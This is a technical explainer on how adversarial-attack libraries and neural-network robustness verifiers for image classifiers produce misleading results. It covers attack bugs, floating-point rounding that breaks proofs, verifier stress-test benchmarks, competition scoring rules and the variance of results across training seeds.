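| APGD, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Inventors' code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% | One start or five |
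| APGD, ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | Inventors' code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% | One start or five |
| APGD, ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Inventors' code, 36.2% | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| APGD, ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97% | Inventors' code, 39.1% | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| FMN, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% | None given |

ART's five starts are a disadvantage only because AttackBench caps the number of passes. Its line search runs APGD at ten values of ε, which leaves about 200 passes for each value. With five starts, a failed run can use five times as many, and the budget may run out before the search reaches the small values. Without a cap, more starts can only help, so the score of 25.6% is no reason to avoid ART's APGD in an ordinary test at one fixed ε.

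The number of starts may not explain the whole gap, either. ART's version lost much less under ℓ∞, with the same default. The 90.9% comes from a variant of APGD that Croce and Hein designed for ℓ1, whereas AttackBench lists ART's version as ordinary APGD. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ART's version used an average of about 1,500 passes per image, against about 1,900 for the inventors' code, so something other than the cap must have ended the search on many images.

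The ImageNet gap is also hard to attribute to the loss alone, because on CIFAR-10 the same two programs came within about two points of each other under both norms. For ImageNet under ℓ2, the paper's table of the best attacks contradicts the 36.2% figure, since it lists the inventors' code among the versions with results similar to AdvLib's.

Other differences affect only the amount of computation. The Carlini-Wagner attack and FAB need the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A program can subtract the scores and do one backward pass, or compute the gradient of each score and subtract those. Both methods give the same gradient, but the second needs twice as many backward passes, so it completes fewer steps when computation is capped.

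No library was best at everything. AdvLib performed best overall, but its ℓ2 PGD averaged 55% on CIFAR-10, while TorchAttacks' version averaged 83%. Foolbox's FMN performed far worse than AdvLib's under ℓ2 but practically the same under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

### Bugs that crash and bugs that don't

Some of the programs crashed, which wastes time but doesn't put a wrong number into a paper. The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack stops if it can't find a misclassified starting point for every image in a batch. DeepFool in TorchAttacks and the ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox both tried to read or write outside an array.

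Many attacks have a silent bug: they return the last point of the search instead of the best one, which can make a successful search look like a failure. On the two-input network, the DDN search from earlier found four counterexamples and then moved to a point where the prediction is right. A program that stopped there and returned the last point would report a failure. AttackBench's wrapper saves the best point itself, so the bug doesn't show in its scores, but somebody who calls the same library directly may get a worse result.

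TorchAttacks' version of APGD stopped after one forward pass per batch. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, its success rate was 7.6%, which is just the share of images the network already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it was among the best attacks in the benchmark.

By the formula above, an attack that finds nothing should score zero. This one's published score is 63.2%, higher than the 60.3% for FGSM, which succeeded on 91.7% of the images. The code that computed the scores apparently handles failures differently from the formula. The difference hardly matters for the versions of APGD and FMN in the table above, which eventually succeeded on nearly every image, but it makes the score meaningless for an attack with a low success rate.

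Batching can also weaken an attack without stopping it. Training code usually averages the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. If an attack takes steps proportional to the gradient, a batch of 128 makes every step 128 times shorter. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini Batches May Be Detrimental to Adversarial Training* (Redgrave, 2023) reports that attacks got weaker as batches grew, and that the effect disappeared without the averaging.

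### DeepSec

DeepSec was a platform for comparing attacks and defences, presented at a leading security conference in 2019. Its developers reimplemented the methods to give them a common interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

DeepSec reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, but Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same network. For JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, DeepSec reported 76%, while the existing CleverHans version reached 95%. DeepSec also made mistakes when training a network on PGD attacks: it used the wrong loss, too small a network, and 20 rounds of training instead of 83. These mistakes may be why DeepSec ranked this defense below a weaker kind of training.

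DeepSec's comparisons were also flawed. It generated its attacks on undefended networks and replayed them on the defended ones, so no attack used the gradients of the defence being tested. Its success rates were calculated over different numbers of images. Against the PGD-trained network, one attack had a 39% success rate on the 134 images that had fooled the undefended network, while a stronger, iterative version had a 16.3% rate on 1,000 images. The stronger attack therefore appeared weaker, although it succeeded on 163 images and the other on about 52.

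Carlini also ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If another attack varied as much, a gap of up to about 19 points between a single run of each could be due to chance. DeepSec did not report how much its results varied between runs.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a later comparison, avoided coding errors in the defences by using their authors' own code and trained networks. It cites DeepSec's mistakes as a reason for doing so. Using the original code doesn't help if that code is wrong, as happened with Sabre.

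### Sabre

Sabre, which is unrelated to the training method SABR, is a defence that filters an image before passing it to a classifier. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive releases of the code, each time by changing a single line.

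| Release | What was wrong with the gradient | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA replaced a good gradient with a cruder one | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient of the wrong sign | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10; 21% attack success on MNIST |
| Third | Another rounding step had a gradient of zero | Skip the rounding during the search | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
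| Fourth | PGD steps raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Reverse the steps | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

BPDA, which substitutes a smoother function in the backward pass, therefore caused the bug in the first release but fixed the problem in the second. In the third, the rounding was restored for the final test, so the counterexamples fooled the complete defence.

Sabre's second release kept some robustness on MNIST, but only because it rounded every pixel to black or white. A change of 0.3 can't push a fully black or white pixel past the halfway point. Carlini notes that a 2017 paper had reported only 13% attack success against this kind of rounding alone, so Sabre made the rounding less effective.

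Readers could have suspected a problem without seeing the code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, on images whose values run from 0 to 1. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%).

Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so attacked inputs can end up cleaner than the originals. They accepted the argument about grey images in theory but pointed out that an attack isn't guaranteed to find them. That is true, but it means the 93% reflects the attack and doesn't measure the network's robustness. They also acknowledged that Carlini's first change reduced accuracy to zero.

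The later releases caused a separate problem for reproducing the paper. The fourth release gave 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the unmodified PGD attack, but the paper reported 93%, so Carlini concludes that this release can't be the code behind the published experiments. Diallo and Patras said that it was, although it removed the rounding, which they had earlier described as a necessary part of the defence.

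### Why mistakes usually make a network look robust

Anyone can check a claimed counterexample, and doing so catches bugs that make an attack look too strong, such as a wrongly measured distance or pixel values outside the valid range. A failed attack produces no counterexample to check, so the bugs that go unnoticed are mostly those that make an attack fail when it should succeed. These bugs raise the reported robust accuracy.

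Developers of a new defence also have little reason to debug an attack that fails against it, because the failure is the result they were hoping for. Carlini adds that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a claim of a small improvement.

Errors that make a baseline look less robust also make a new defence look better by comparison, just as a weak attack does. Sabre's paper reported that attacks on a PGD-trained MNIST network succeeded more than 70% of the time, although the usual figure is about 11%. Diallo and Patras attribute the gap to training with 7-step attacks instead of 40-step ones.

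### Tests that expose a faulty attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects the standard advice on testing defences. Several of the tests need no knowledge of the code.

With no limit on ε, an attack should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image with one from another class. TorchAttacks' batched APGD fails this test. But an attack can pass this test and still perform poorly. AdvLib's ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled one CIFAR-10 network on 100% of the images but scored only 0.6%, because the changes it needed were so large.

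Robust accuracy should never rise with ε, because every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. DeepSec's results broke this rule on MNIST, where an attack was less successful at ε = 0.6 than at ε = 0.2. Small rises can be harmless if the attack starts from a random point. For example, on 1,024 inputs that each have a 25% chance of surviving the attack, robust accuracy varies by more than a percentage point from run to run. The raw curve should be checked before each counterexample is carried over to all larger values of ε, because that step removes the rises, which can reveal a faulty attack.

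Running the same attack from two libraries with identical settings can reveal errors that both of these tests miss. The comparison has to cover every norm in use. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, TorchAttacks' FAB and the original code had the same scores under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, with the same number of passes, the original succeeded on 94% of the images and TorchAttacks' version on 5%. The network already misclassified all or nearly all of that 5% before the attack. Agreement between two libraries is weak evidence that the code is correct if one copied it from the other.

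If two implementations of an attack give different results, the user can keep the smaller valid change for each image. For attacks at one fixed ε, the SecML-Torch tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* shows how to keep the strongest result for each image across several runs. SecML-Torch can call both Foolbox and AdvLib.

Another quick test is to run the attack on a classifier with a known radius. For the margin 1 − x1 − x2, the distance from (0, 0) to the boundary is 0.5 under ℓ∞, about 0.707 under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ1. An attack that returns a smaller distance is calculating distance incorrectly, and one that returns a much larger distance on such an easy problem has a bug or bad settings.

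### Have the libraries been corrected?

Maintainers fix bugs in attack code, including some in attacks that people now rely on. AdvLib's developers repaired PDGD and PDPGD in version 0.1.2, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of adv-lib*. PDPGD later ranked among the best attacks in AttackBench. *Adversarial Library* (2025), the notes for version 0.2.3, lists a new DeepFool and a better choice of the wrong class in FAB. According to PyUp, Foolbox 2.4.0 corrected gradients that had broken DeepFool for batches of more than one image. Foolbox 3.3.3 repaired the AdamPGD attacks, which had never used the Adam optimiser, according to Safety CLI. Anyone who ran these attacks before the fixes may have published robust accuracies that are too high.

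Nothing obvious in the current TorchAttacks source code would make APGD stop after one pass, so either the maintainers have fixed the fault or it came from the way AttackBench called the library. APGD in TorchAttacks still defaults to only 10 steps with the cross-entropy loss, whereas AutoAttack runs 100 steps and also uses the DLR loss. It is unclear whether ART still defaults to five starts, so it is safer to set the number explicitly. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues), the packaged successor to AttackBench, marks the DeepFool implementation in DeepRobust, another attack library, as "not functional yet".

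AttackBench's developers warn on their website that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results, and that the field may have to completely re-evaluate its state of the art. That seems too pessimistic for the networks in the RobustBench ranking, which relies on AutoAttack's own package rather than the rewritten versions. The warning fits papers that ran a library's attack with its default settings and never compared the result with a second implementation.

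## When is a proof of robustness wrong?

A wrong proof is more serious than a faulty attack, because people rely on a proof to rule out every counterexample. A proof can be wrong for two main reasons. Computers round numbers, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one the verifier analyzes, and the verifier's code can contain bugs.

### A sum that depends on its order

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218.

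In single precision, adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again. A program that works from left to right gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so both sums come to 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like these to show how a correct proof can fail in practice.

Suppose somebody writes the constant score of 1 in the two-input network as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic, the robustness radius at (0, 0) is still 0.5. But a program that adds from left to right in single precision gives the correct class a score of 0. The two classes then tie at (0, 0), and the prediction is wrong at (0.01, 0), where the other class scores 0.02. The program's robustness radius is therefore zero, although a verifier could correctly prove that the network is robust in exact arithmetic for every ε below 0.5.

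A proof and a valid counterexample at the same ε don't always mean that the verifier has a bug. The proof may be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, and the counterexample may occur only when the program runs, because of rounding.

### Counterexamples to verified claims

Most networks don't add and subtract numbers as large as 2²⁴. Their rounding errors are tiny, and can change a prediction only where the margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found a way to produce such cases. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on two small networks trained to resist PGD attacks. One classified MNIST digits with ε = 0.1, and the other classified CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and did the following:

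1. Darken the image until the proof only just succeeds. At the final brightness MIPVerify proves robustness, but if the brightness factor drops by another 10⁻⁷ or less, it no longer does.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed input whose margin is as low as possible. By the verifier's calculation, this margin is barely positive.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per value, without leaving the allowed region. Keep the changes that lower the margin computed by the running program, and repeat up to 1,000 times.

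The last step works because rounding makes the program's output jump irregularly when the input changes by such small amounts. The jumps also depend on how the program computes its convolutions, the layers that apply one small filter across the image. Jia and Rinard tried five versions of the convolution code, and the table shows how many of the 32 images they found a counterexample for with each version.

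| Convolution code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

In total, the random search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which explains its high counts. The 238 failures don't show that the other proofs hold for the program. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. Most failures started from a larger margin, often because MIPVerify had timed out while looking for the lowest one.

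It was harder to make CROWN produce a wrong proof. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are loose, so it stops producing proofs well before the true boundary, and this gap absorbs small rounding errors.

The gap does not protect against a network built to mislead the verifier. Jia and Rinard built one with two scores, a constant 10⁻⁷ and the output of a ReLU that, in exact arithmetic, is zero throughout the allowed region. They chose the bias so that the ReLU's input reaches zero but never exceeds it. CROWN merges the earlier layers into one calculation and proves that the ReLU never activates. The running program computes the layers one at a time, and on some allowed inputs its rounding errors push the ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷. Jia and Rinard found counterexamples with all five versions of the convolution code. They also point out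 that multiplying the scores by 10⁷ and limiting them to between −2 and 2 would make them look ordinary.

### The exact network and the deployed one

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the exact network, from practical soundness, where they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. The program's output depends on the number format and the order of additions, and parallel hardware can change that order from one run to the next.

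One test of verifiers' practical soundness used an MNIST network with a hidden switch, a neuron that adds up constants. Depending on the sum, the network either works normally, with an accuracy of 98.11%, or misclassifies almost everything, with an accuracy of 0.11%. In the table, ω is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect, which is 2²⁴ in single precision and 2⁵³ in double precision.

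| Hidden sum | Exact value | Result that causes errors | Settings in which errors occurred | Verifier set-ups misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω + 1 − ω | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the version | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 blocks, each with four terms of ω/4, a 1 and four terms of −ω/4 | 15 | Anything but 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 terms of 2/512, then ω − ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

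For the sum in the top row, the settings were single and double precision. For the other sums, each setting combined one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and a batch size of one or ten images. Changing only the batch size could operate the switch. With the 15-block sum, the network's accuracy in PyTorch on a GPU was 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

The ten set-ups covered eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN. A set-up failed if it proved any of the first 100 MNIST test images robust. None failed on the 15-block sum, because its exact value already causes errors, so a theoretically sound verifier can't prove robustness. With the two sums below it in the table, the exact network works normally and the proofs about it are correct. Four set-ups still proved none of the images robust with the sum whose exact value is 2. Szász and colleagues attribute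 this to luck, since the verifiers' bounds could have happened to include 0 because they were wider or because the terms were added in a different order.

One proof seems to have been wrong even about the network in exact arithmetic, which goes further than they say. They tested single-precision β-CROWN on the version of ω + 1 − ω that causes errors in double precision, where the sum is 1. The exact sum is also 1, so the network must misbehave in exact arithmetic too.

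No tested setting triggered the errors, so the result for the 512 ones is less alarming than it looks. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect the switch, because it is very hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use.

### How likely is this by accident?

In both studies, the researchers constructed the failures. Jia and Rinard had to adjust each image's brightness to within 10⁻⁷ of the point where the proof fails, and Szász and colleagues had to insert the switch.

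An ordinary image is unlikely to lie so close to the limit. Suppose the radii of a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and rounding moves the decision boundary by a millionth. At any given ε, this would affect about one image in 100,000, so most likely none in the CIFAR-10 test set. Timeouts change certified accuracy far more than rounding does.

The risk is larger if people verify a network in one format and run it in a much less precise one. The bfloat16 format, which many AI chips use to save time and memory, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. Jia and Rinard also cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify gave wrong results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned "not a number" on networks with some connections removed.

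So rounding is unlikely to make a proof wrong for people who verify their own network and run it in the same number format. But people can't rely on a proof to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, because the stranger may have built it to mislead the verifier.

### Closing the gap

The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 lies between the storable numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The verifier uses these as the ends of an interval and subtracts 2²⁴ from both, which gives an interval from 0 to 2. This contains both the exact value, 1, and the program's result, 0.

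If the verifier calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead, nothing needs rounding and the interval contains only 1. A program that adds in the other order still returns 0, which is outside the interval. Outward rounding always covers the exact value, but Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, it is certain to cover the program's result only if the verifier adds in the same order as the program, or in the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect that finding the latter order is NP-hard.

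PyRAT is a current verifier whose developers promise floating-point soundness, but only when it runs on a CPU. It can also use GPUs for large networks, and Ladner and colleagues ran it on machines with GPUs in the 2026 competition, so the promise may not cover all of its proofs there. Szász and colleagues didn't test PyRAT.

Quantised networks avoid the problem by restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps. If both are multiples of 1/16, their products and the sums of those products are all multiples of 1/256. As long as the rounding error in a sum is below 1/512, the program can recover the exact value by rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256, so the order of addition no longer matters. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for these networks than for ordinary ones. Binarised networks are the extreme case,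 and the 2026 competition showed that they can be very hard to verify.

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. When the tools had no description of mathematical library functions, they gave 1,018 definite answers in 7,296 runs. Of these answers, 225 were wrong, which is 22% of the definite answers but only about 3% of all runs. Ten of the errors were false proofs, and the rest were reports of violations that didn't exist. Giving the tools the code of the musl mathematical library cut the number of errors to 95, but false proofs rose to 27 and three of the tools no longer settled any task. The most reliable tool, ESBMC, settled 162 tasks, fewer than a fifth of the total, without a mistake when it had no library code.

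One can also leave a safety gap, for example by verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, since a manipulated network can be built to amplify rounding errors by any amount. The gap is still a sensible precaution for ordinary networks, because it makes the claimed ε only slightly smaller. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with rounding in another kind of proof, which uses bounds on how steeply the network's output can change.

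### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the network's arithmetic, but its theorem assumes true Gaussian noise, which can take any real value. A computer can only produce noise from a finite list of numbers.

Suppose a network's input is a single number and the program draws noise in multiples of 0.001. Adding this noise to 0.5 always gives a multiple of 0.001, but adding it to 0.5004 never does. A network could return class A for multiples of 0.001 and class B for everything else. All 100,000 noisy copies of 0.5 would then get class A, so with σ = 0.25 the usual calculation gives a certified radius of 0.95. But the smoothed classifier returns class B at 0.5004, so the true radius around 0.5 is at most 0.0004.

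Real noise has much finer steps, and an ordinarily trained network is unlikely to depend on them. As with ordinary verifiers, the main danger is a network built to exploit the rounding.

### Networks with known answers

A bug in a verification tool can produce a false proof on any network, even a harmless one. The false proof is hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer on an ordinary test. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, the competition treats the input as robust and gives the false proof full points.

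Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, therefore built VeriStress-GT, a program that generates networks for which the right answer is known in advance. Several of its constructions are simple enough to check by hand. One of them uses pairs of ReLUs that can't both be off. With a single input x and a single pair, let

z1 = 0.1 + x and z2 = 0.1 − x.

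In this example, the correct class has the score max(relu(z1), relu(z2)), and every other class has the score 0. The sum of z1 and z2 is 0.2 for every x, so the larger one is at least 0.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 for every input, and the prediction is robust at every ε.

A verifier may still fail to prove robustness. At ε = 0.5 around x = 0, both z1 and z2 range from −0.4 to 0.6, so both ReLUs are unstable. A method that treats them separately has to allow for both being off at once, which gives a lower bound of 0 and no proof. The full construction uses up to 128 pairs, each with its own direction in a 100-dimensional input space, and the correct class's score is the lowest of the pair scores. This makes the proof harder without changing the answer. PyRAT proved all 14 such instances, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved 6, and Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, proved 2.

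Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances. Marabou reported counterexamples for five instances, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum, which uses star sets, for one. All eight reports must be false, because the instances are robust. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. Many of the false reports came from numerical tolerances, particularly on instances where Troxell and colleagues had computed the exact radius and set ε to 0.999 times that radius. On the two-input network, this would mean ε = 0.4995, where the smallest margin is 0.001.

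The 225 answers are not equally certain. For 31 instances, a mixed-integer program computed the exact radius, and ε was sometimes 0.9999 times that radius. Jia and Rinard exploited this kind of calculation. For another 22 instances, which use polynomials instead of ReLUs, Troxell and colleagues searched for the decision boundary from 50 random starting points and found nothing, but a failed search doesn't prove that these instances are robust. The other 172 answers follow from algebra.

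A test on a robust instance can reveal a false counterexample but not a false proof. Troxell and colleagues therefore also set ε above the exact radius, where a counterexample must exist, and found that one popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, sometimes reported a proof. The faulty routine checked each wrong class in turn but returned only the result for the last, so the verifier declared a prediction robust if an earlier class could win and the last could not. The developers have since fixed the bug. A test on a small binary classifier, such as the two-input network, would have missed it because there is only one wrong class to check.

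SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, is a benchmark for catching false proofs. It includes networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD and similar attacks. If a verifier reports a proof on an instance with a planted counterexample, the proof must be wrong, even if every attack fails. The 2026 competition used 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples and some without. No tool earned credit for more than 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples, vibecheck found 39, and PyRAT found 7. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found none.

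Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means setting each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Each network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. One of its outputs reaches 1 when all the conditions hold, and the other stays at 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when its puzzle has a solution.

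### Which counterexamples count?

When tools disagree, the competition puts the burden of proof on the one that reports a counterexample. The organisers run the network on the reported input and check the result, but rounding complicates this check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs and outputs that were within a small tolerance of the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that, under this rule, two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

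For example, let ε be 0.49995 on the two-input network. The smallest margin is 0.0001, so a verifier can prove robustness. Another tool might report the point (0.50003, 0), where the margin is −0.00006. This point lies 0.00008 outside the allowed region, so a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would accept it as a counterexample. The tolerance in effect enlarges ε to 0.50005, where the prediction is no longer robust.

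In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a processor. They then sorted the results as follows:

- If the outputs also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct and could overturn another tool's proof.
- If the outputs missed the conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool received no penalty, but its counterexample couldn't overturn a proof.
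- Otherwise the answer counted as wrong.

Under the rule, an almost-valid counterexample does not count against a correct proof. Both answers may still earn points. Ladner and colleagues write that almost-valid counterexamples received full points, but also that only exact ones earned the regular score.

The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ also does not scale with the scores. Dividing both scores of the two-input network by 100,000 reduces the margin at (0, 0) to 0.00001, so for any ε below 0.5, every allowed point would count as a near miss. A tolerance relative to the typical size of the scores would avoid this.

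Fixing the software version makes the check reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases still depends on the implementation. The reference run uses rounded arithmetic, so a counterexample that passes there might fail on another system.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The main track had 1,135 wrong answers. These include reported counterexamples that came without a valid input, so not all the wrong answers are false proofs.

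| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted MNIST digits, 3 on aircraft networks |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
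| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer attributes its penalties to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. SuperSimple's errors on SAT ReLU may come from rounding. A valid counterexample there needs an output of exactly 0, so a lower bound that rounding pushes slightly above 0 would produce a false proof. The other five tools received no penalties.

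A tool can have no recorded errors and still be unsound. SobolBox samples the input region and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer says that its "unsat" answers are unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs, because no other tool produced a valid counterexample in those cases. Most of these answers are probably right, but they show only that SobolBox's search found no counterexample, and the results table counts them the same as α,β-CROWN's proofs.

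ACT includes an automatic check that would help any verifier. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether every neuron's value lies within the calculated bounds. If a value falls outside them by more than rounding can explain, there is a bug, even if the prediction doesn't change. But the check can miss errors that affect only a small part of the region, and it didn't prevent ACT from giving wrong answers.

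The organisers eventually want to require tools to write out their proofs, so that a separate program can check them as it now checks counterexamples. For branch and bound, the proof could list the branches and the multipliers for each, and the checker would confirm that the branches cover the whole region and that every bound is positive. Such a checker could be much simpler than a verifier and would catch mistakes like returning only the last class's result. The proof would still apply only to the exact network unless the checker also accounted for rounding in the deployed program.

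## Does the result survive retraining or a different computer?

Retraining a network with the same recipe can change its robustness figure, and a verifier may return different results for the same weights on another computer. Published figures often come from one network per method and one computer, so readers need to know how much retraining or switching computers could change them.

### Ten seeds, one recipe

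Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Le and Cao used different seeds to train ten networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. All twenty were small four-layer networks with ordinary training. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove robustness on the first 100 test images of each dataset. They also split these images into two halves and calculated how strongly the networks' results on one half correlated with those on the other.

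| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
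| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The best and worst MNIST networks were 83 points apart in robustness, while their accuracy on undisturbed images had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao emphasise this contrast, which their method partly produced. They stopped each training run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. This rule also let some networks train for longer than others, which may have added to the spread in robustness.

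The choice of ε matters even more. Suppose three training runs of the two-input network give the correct class a constant score of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The radii at (0, 0) are then 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. All three networks are robust at ε = 0.4 and none is at ε = 0.6, but at ε = 0.48 one fails and two pass. When ε lies between two networks' radii, even a modest difference in radius means that one network scores 0% on this input and the other 100%.

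Le and Cao chose a range of ε in which the share of proofs falls from high to low. The radius here is the largest ε at which the verifier finds a proof in time. We can estimate how much the radii varied on MNIST by assuming that they follow a bell curve within each network, and that the centres of these curves follow another bell curve across networks. The published means and the spread at ε = 0.007 then imply that the typical radius had a standard deviation of about 0.0009 across seeds, or 12% of its average. Under the same assumptions, the spreads at the other two values of ε would be 21 and 23 points, close to the measured 22.3 and 20.5.

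The networks' true robustness may differ even less, because timeouts also lower the share of proofs. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) tested ordinarily trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.02, almost three times Le and Cao's middle value. The benchmark's results page, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, gives these figures for four convolutional networks and 100 images. AI2, a branch-and-bound verifier, had 60 seconds per image.

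| Neurons | Still correct under PGD | Proved robust by AI2 | Average time for AI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,814 | 92% | 89% | 7.9 s |
| 24,042 | 95% | 90% | 48.9 s |
| 48,074 | 93% | 0% | 60 s |
| 176,138 | 97% | 0% | 60 s |

The share of proofs drops to zero on the two largest networks because AI2 times out, while PGD finds hardly any counterexamples on them. Le and Cao's networks have a different architecture and were checked with a better verifier. Still, most of their missing proofs at ε = 0.007 are probably due to timeouts, so the seeds may have changed how hard the networks were to verify more than how robust they were.

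The largest ε in the frost experiment is less than a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so no other image stored on that scale lies within ε of the original.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

If one network gets more proofs than the others, it may really be easier to prove robust, or the test images may happen to suit it. On MNIST the first explanation is clearly right, since the networks' proof counts on the two halves of the test images have a correlation of at least 0.966. Le and Cao cite an earlier study that found almost no such consistency in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.031 between networks' results on two test sets.

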